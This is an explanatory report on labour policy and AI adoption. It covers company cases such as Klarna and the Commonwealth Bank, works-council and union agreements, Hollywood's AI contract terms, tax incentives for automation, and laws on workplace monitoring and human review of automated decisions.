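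In May 2025 Klarna seemed to change course. Siemiatkowski said focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. But Ivanova reports that the new scheme had only two freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson said Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left. The company partly reversed its decision about customer service because of the quality of the service, not because workers had stopped cooperating.

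By February 2026 Klarna had fewer than 3,000 employees, down from more than 7,000 in 2022. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that the CEO, Siemiatkowski, expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030 but foresaw no layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. At that rate, a company of 3,000 that hired nobody would shrink to 1,920 in two years, so Klarna can eliminate a third of its jobs without layoffs.

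Siemiatkowski also said that employees' pay had risen by nearly 50%, so by his account Klarna kept its promise. If pay and staff numbers changed over the same period, the total wage bill still fell by about a third. Employees stay for five years on average, and someone who plans to leave soon has more to gain from higher pay now than from job security. This may be why a promise about pay worked without one about jobs. However, these figures come from Klarna itself, which was preparing to go public for part of this time and so had a reason to emphasise savings from AI.

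### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was answering calls. The bank had not promised to keep the workers. According to Information Age, a spokesperson said that "some roles and work can change" and that the bank would review the skills it needed.

The bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls, but the workers' union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

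In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and reports that it said the roles were not redundant. The bank said it had made an error, while the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from workers. Both could be true, since the pressure may have forced the bank to recheck its figures.

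The workers could challenge the bank because they knew how busy the phones were. One agent would have seen only her own calls, but the union could gather reports from many agents. The reversal does not commit the bank to keeping these jobs if a later bot does reduce calls. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* quotes the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, as saying "this is no victory lap".

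### Paying workers to train their AI counterparts

A large consulting firm is testing a more direct answer to the commitment problem. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial that began in July 2026, in which the firm invited about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. The firm offers a randomly chosen half of the teams credit for the agents they create, through recognition, better chances of promotion and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other teams don't hear about these rewards.

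The researchers will measure who signs up, and whether each person's decision depends on how many colleagues with similar knowledge sign up. An employee may see little point in refusing if a colleague is going to teach the AI the same things. The trial runs until July 2027, and the researchers expect only 10% to 20% of those invited to respond, so the results may not represent the whole firm.

The portable rights keep some of their value even if the firm later dismisses the employee, whereas recognition inside the firm and a better chance of promotion would then be worth little to her. The firm offers all three rewards together, so the trial cannot show which of them persuades people to share.

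## Policies that affect whether firms assist or replace workers

The consulting firm that is rewarding employees for training AI agents set the rewards itself and can reduce them later. Laws and collective agreements are harder to reverse. They can give workers a say before a firm introduces new software, make workers more expensive to replace, or reserve a task for a person. They can also keep people in jobs that have become dull, so evidence that a policy saves jobs doesn't show that it improves them.

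### A say before the software arrives

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and management needs the council's agreement to use technology that monitors their performance. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares the contact centres of two similar telecoms companies, one German and one Norwegian. The German works council negotiated general rules in advance. Management had to consult it before buying new technology and outline the digital changes planned for the next two years. At the Norwegian company, talks broke down over software that recorded workers' screens. The union went to Norway's Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring was illegal.

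In Greco's *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (2023), Doellgast says the ruling led management to resume negotiations. The German approach can prevent harm before anyone buys the software, whereas the Norwegian union had to complain about a system already in use. But Norway's data protection law covers all workers, while many German workers have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

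Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization (ILO), describe limits on employee monitoring at Deutsche Telekom. Managers may gather performance data only for groups of at least five employees. An employee can see her own figures, but her team leader may not ask for them, so she can use the data to improve without her manager using it to rank her. The company also may not use speech analysis to monitor employees' emotions.

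A 2010 agreement at Deutsche Telekom addresses replacement by requiring management to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, and to train its own employees for new jobs if automation affects theirs. This protects the company's employees partly at the expense of its subcontractors' workers.

Service employees at the German insurer Provinzial may use ChatGPT under a provisional agreement that it should make work easier and not eliminate jobs. Only the employee can open their chat history. One stated purpose of the trial is to learn how the tool affects the skill level of the work, including any deskilling.

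Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas used a similar right to regain some autonomy. They had always chosen the order in which they cleaned rooms, until one employer introduced an app that set the order for them. Their union, which in 2018 had won the right to bargain over new technology, asked for the app's monitoring data. The workers used the data to prove that their work had intensified. A member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app gave them and showed the maps to the app's developers. The employer then agreed to terms that restored their discretion.

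### Job security and cooperation

Doellgast and colleagues conclude that unions are best able to steer firms towards assisting workers when the unions have a strong collective voice and employers have few means of "exit". Exit means getting out of existing commitments to the workforce, for example through layoffs, outsourcing or deskilling. Job guarantees, high minimum standards and training commitments limit exit. Like severance pay, these measures may also ease the commitment problem.

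The ILO cases can't show how often this works. The researchers found them through conferences and recommendations from contacts and interviewed mostly worker representatives, so they were more likely to hear about successes. In a 2023 German survey they cite, about half of the companies and works councils described their relations over AI as cooperative and the other half described conflict. At one German logistics company, an agreement stopped management from using new software to cut jobs or raise targets. But workers had no ongoing role in introducing the system, because they knew much less about it than management did.

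O'Brady and Doellgast found that unions can reduce emotional exhaustion, based on 1,894 observations, interviews and focus groups in American call centres. Their data predate generative AI, and unions may be more effective where managers already treat workers better.

Studies of legal reforms offer stronger causal evidence, though they concern older technology and mostly seats on company boards rather than works councils. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers representation in firms with at least 150 employees. The law improved job quality slightly, if at all, and slightly raised productivity and use of capital. A 2008 law on representation in the workplace itself had similarly limited effects. In Germany, Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform abolished compulsory board seats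 for workers in new stock corporations. Companies with the seats invested more, outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce, but did not pay more.

These results are evidence against the fear that worker representatives block investment, but they also suggest that representation alone does little for the average job. The German telecoms agreements may achieve more because works councils can refuse a monitoring system, while worker representatives who hold a minority of board seats can only argue against it.

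### Hollywood and the price of an AI draft

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms in 2023, after a 148-day strike. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* sets them out:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it writes can count as "literary material".
- A company must tell a writer if it gives her material that AI generated.
- A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require her to.
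- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer instead of paying her a rewrite fee.

The last term removes most of the saving from hiring writers to correct AI drafts. Suppose a studio pays 100 for a first draft and 40 for a rewrite. If it generated the draft almost free and hired a writer to fix it, it would save 60 without the rule and nothing with it. Translators, by contrast, usually earn less for correcting a machine's draft. The agreement protects writers' pay better than the content of their work, because a studio can still hand a writer an AI draft and ask her to improve it.

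Writers ratified a new agreement in April 2026 with 90% in favour, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms. Under a new provision, a company that licenses writers' scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, according to WGA's summary.

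The new contract term gives writers information but no guaranteed share of the licence fee. Their position is therefore similar to the top customer-service agents' position when their chats trained a tool for their colleagues, except that the writers have a union that will hear about the deal. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the contract summary "fairly light" on AI.

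After a 118-day strike in 2023, film and television actors won rules on the use of digital replicas. According to the ILO paper by Doellgast and colleagues, a studio that uses a replica of a performer needs her consent and must pay her as much as if she had performed, so it saves little on her fee. Actors have weaker protection against synthetic performers, which are characters that AI creates without copying a particular person, because there is no obvious person to pay.

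### American call-centre contracts

Some American call-centre unions have negotiated terms on AI. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reports that a three-year contract at Frontier Communications in California sets up a process for dealing with AI tools, so management no longer decides alone. After a one-day strike, workers at the National Abortion Hotline won protection against AI that their employer introduces unilaterally, according to CWA. NABET-CWA's *CWA Legacy T Members Ratify New Contract With AT&T* reports that one group of AT&T workers got a joint committee to discuss AI's potential effects.

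A rule that an outside arbitrator can enforce constrains employers more than a committee that can only discuss an AI tool. Journalists at Politico took management to arbitration for introducing AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract, and won. This evidence comes from the unions themselves and describes the contract terms, not any later change in the work.

Other contracts may influence how AI affects work without mentioning AI. About 300 DirecTV call-centre workers won twice as much time between calls in 2026, according to NABET-CWA's *DirecTV Customer Service Workers Ratify New Contract*. The longer break directly limits how intense the work can become, whatever software the company uses. If AI leaves agents with only the hard calls, they will have more time to recover between them.

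Verizon's 2026 union contracts require the company to hire a minimum number of employees and to send a guaranteed share of calls to union members instead of contractors. In the Mid-Atlantic region, Verizon must hire 140 sales and service employees and 140 technical support employees by August 2030, according to CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2026). CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026) lists at least 280 call-centre hires in New York and New England. In the Mid-Atlantic region, the guaranteed share of sales and service calls rises to 73% by 2029.

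These terms protect jobs better against outsourcing than against AI. Suppose customers make 1,000 calls and union members must get 73% of those that reach a person. They get 730 calls if no bot answers any, but only 438 if a bot resolves 400, because their share applies only to the remaining 600. A hiring minimum is firmer, but staff could still shrink if the company hires 280 people and more than 280 leave. To protect the number of jobs, a union would need a minimum for total staff.

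Nobody knows exactly how many collective bargaining agreements cover AI. OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* describes a database that held 23 agreements on AI and algorithmic management when it opened in March 2024. DAIR Institute's *Contract Language* describes a later American inventory of clauses on workplace technology in general, taken from more than 175 of the over 500 agreements that researchers reviewed. Both are collections of examples for negotiators, so their growth may partly reflect better searching.

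### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes can lead a firm to choose a machine even when a worker would cost less before tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour was about 25% to 34%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after a 2017 reform, mainly because firms could deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years.

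Tax can encourage "so-so" automation by making a machine cheaper for the firm than a worker, even when the machine uses more resources. Suppose that, before tax, a task costs 100 if a worker does it and 105 if a machine does it. With a tax of 28% on labour and 5% on the machine, the firm pays 128 for the worker and 110.25 for the machine, so it saves 17.75 by choosing the machine. It would choose the machine at any pre-tax cost below about 122.

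In one simulation, replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%. This estimate depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines.

The gap between the two rates narrowed when the immediate deduction began to shrink in 2023. It widened again when a July 2025 law permanently restored the deduction for equipment bought after 19 January of that year. The law also let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development. Today's rate is probably closer to the 5% estimate than the 10% one, but the 5% estimate is not a measurement for 2026.

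The comparison between taxes on equipment and taxes on wages also applies less directly to AI than to factory robots. An employer deducts a monthly AI subscription from its taxable profits, just as it deducts wages. The company that owns the data centre receives the favourable tax treatment for equipment, which affects the employer's choice only if it lowers the subscription price. The taxes on wages apply to the worker whether or not the price falls.

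Tax cuts that encourage firms to buy equipment don't necessarily reduce employment. Mark Curtis and co-authors found that when American factories could deduct the cost of equipment sooner, they bought more of it and also employed more people, because lower costs let them expand. Average pay did not rise. The employment result may not apply to AI agents, since factory workers often operate the new machines, while an AI agent that answers customers may not need a worker beside it.

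Critics of a tax on automation argue that officials can't identify what to tax. A firm can use the same AI licence to assist workers or to replace them, and a tax on the licence would discourage both uses. The tax could also slow useful innovation or send the work to countries without it. In the example above, the government would have to tax the machine at about 22% before the firm chose the worker. It could instead cut the tax on labour to about 10%, which avoids defining automation but requires revenue from somewhere else.

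A temporary tax on robots is easier to justify. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in a model that a government should tax robots until the workers who chose routine occupations before automation have retired. The tax helps these workers, who can no longer easily change occupation, but keeping it longer would wastefully encourage young people to enter work that machines do better.

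### Laws on monitoring and automated decisions

Laws that limit monitoring mostly affect how a firm manages the workers it keeps. Several are in force, others have yet to take effect, and some of the most ambitious American bills have not become law.

| Rule | Status | Main effect at work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | In force since February 2025 | Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons |
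| EU AI Act, duties for "high-risk" uses | Originally due in August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Human oversight and notice to workers when AI helps to allocate tasks, evaluate, promote or dismiss |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Adopted in 2024, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for national laws | A person must decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account |
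| New York monitoring law | In force since May 2022 | Written notice of electronic monitoring to new employees |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | Notice of AI in employment decisions, and no discriminatory use |
| California privacy rules | Employers must comply from January 2027 | Notice of significant automated decisions, and a way to opt out or appeal to a person |
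| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have required human review before automated discipline or dismissal |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2025 | Would let callers learn that they are talking to AI and ask for a person in the United States |

The EU ban on emotion recognition applies to biometric data such as voices and faces. It therefore covers call-scoring software that infers an agent's mood from the sound of her voice, but not software that labels her words in a transcript as "negative". An employer could drop the voice scores and keep the transcript scores. Unions quoted in the ILO paper also object that the EU AI Act relies too much on employers' voluntary compliance.

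Notice is the weakest of these protections. An agent who knows that software scores her calls can prepare a complaint, but her targets and pace of work stay the same. Notice is more useful when someone can act on it, as the union in Norway did by going to the data protection authority.

The call-centre bill would instead preserve demand for human agents. It could also leave them with mostly hard calls, since callers with simple questions would probably accept the bot's answer.

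### A real job or a signature

If the law requires a person to approve a decision, the employer can comply by giving her enough time, information and authority to change it, but it is cheaper to have her approve it without a real review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed rejections of claims with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to exercise medical judgement. Cigna disputed the report.

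That system was older and simpler than today's AI, but better software may make the problem worse, because reviewers who find fewer mistakes have less reason to look for them. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally could not do this checking. He warned that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system seem safe and take the blame when it fails.

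Newer rules are meant to define what counts as real human review. Under California's privacy rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The EU Platform Work Directive requires reviewers to have the training and authority to override the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Without that protection, a reviewer who often overrules a system her manager has paid for may fear for her job.

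Neither rule guarantees reviewers enough time to check each decision. A reviewer with 480 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, however much authority she has. An inspector could check her workload and how often she overrules the software, though she may rarely overrule it because it is usually right.

Medical licensing does more to keep a whole task in human hands. In the United States, a qualified doctor must interpret every mammogram, so a clinic can use AI to assist her but not to replace her. To stay qualified, she must have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. This rule was meant to maintain skill, but it long predates today's AI and doesn't require her to read any mammograms without it. She could therefore meet the requirement and still lose the ability to work unaided.

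Such rules have drawbacks. If software could safely clear most normal scans, paying doctors to read them would delay other patients and fill the doctors' days with repetitive work. American dockworkers accepted a similar trade-off in their 2025 contract, described in the ILO paper, which requires employers to assign at least one worker to each additional autonomous crane. The rule guarantees a job, but the worker may have little to do except watch.

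### Training, public purchasing and research

A training subsidy makes it cheaper to keep a worker whose tasks have changed. In 2024, banks in Brazil agreed with a union to fund 3,000 scholarships for women to study subjects such as data analysis and programming, because automation was removing customer-service jobs that many women held. Doellgast and colleagues report the agreement but no results from the courses.

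The best evaluations of training concern people who change jobs. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for a particular industry, such as health care or information technology. Several programmes raised earnings by more than 10%. But they selected motivated applicants and predate generative AI, so they offer little guidance on training an accountant to check an AI system's work in her present job. The Danish survey also gives reason for caution, since training alone was associated with fewer reported benefits. A subsidy may also pay for courses that firms would have provided anyway.

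Governments can also influence whether firms use AI to assist or replace workers as customers, because they pay for much of health care and education. In a 2023 policy memo, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed that governments build their own AI expertise, partly to advise on which tools to adopt in these services. They also proposed that governments fund research into AI that complements human skill, which private firms have too little reason to pay for.

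Funding a tool meant to assist workers doesn't ensure that employers will use it that way. A grant for software that helps nurses could produce a system that lets a hospital employ fewer of them. A public buyer has more control than a research funder, because it can set conditions on use as well as on design. For example, a public hospital could make part of an AI scribe's price depend on whether doctors work fewer evenings, and agree with their union not to fill the saved time with extra appointments. The case for such contracts rests on reasoning about incentives, which hospitals could test by first introducing the contracts in randomly chosen departments.
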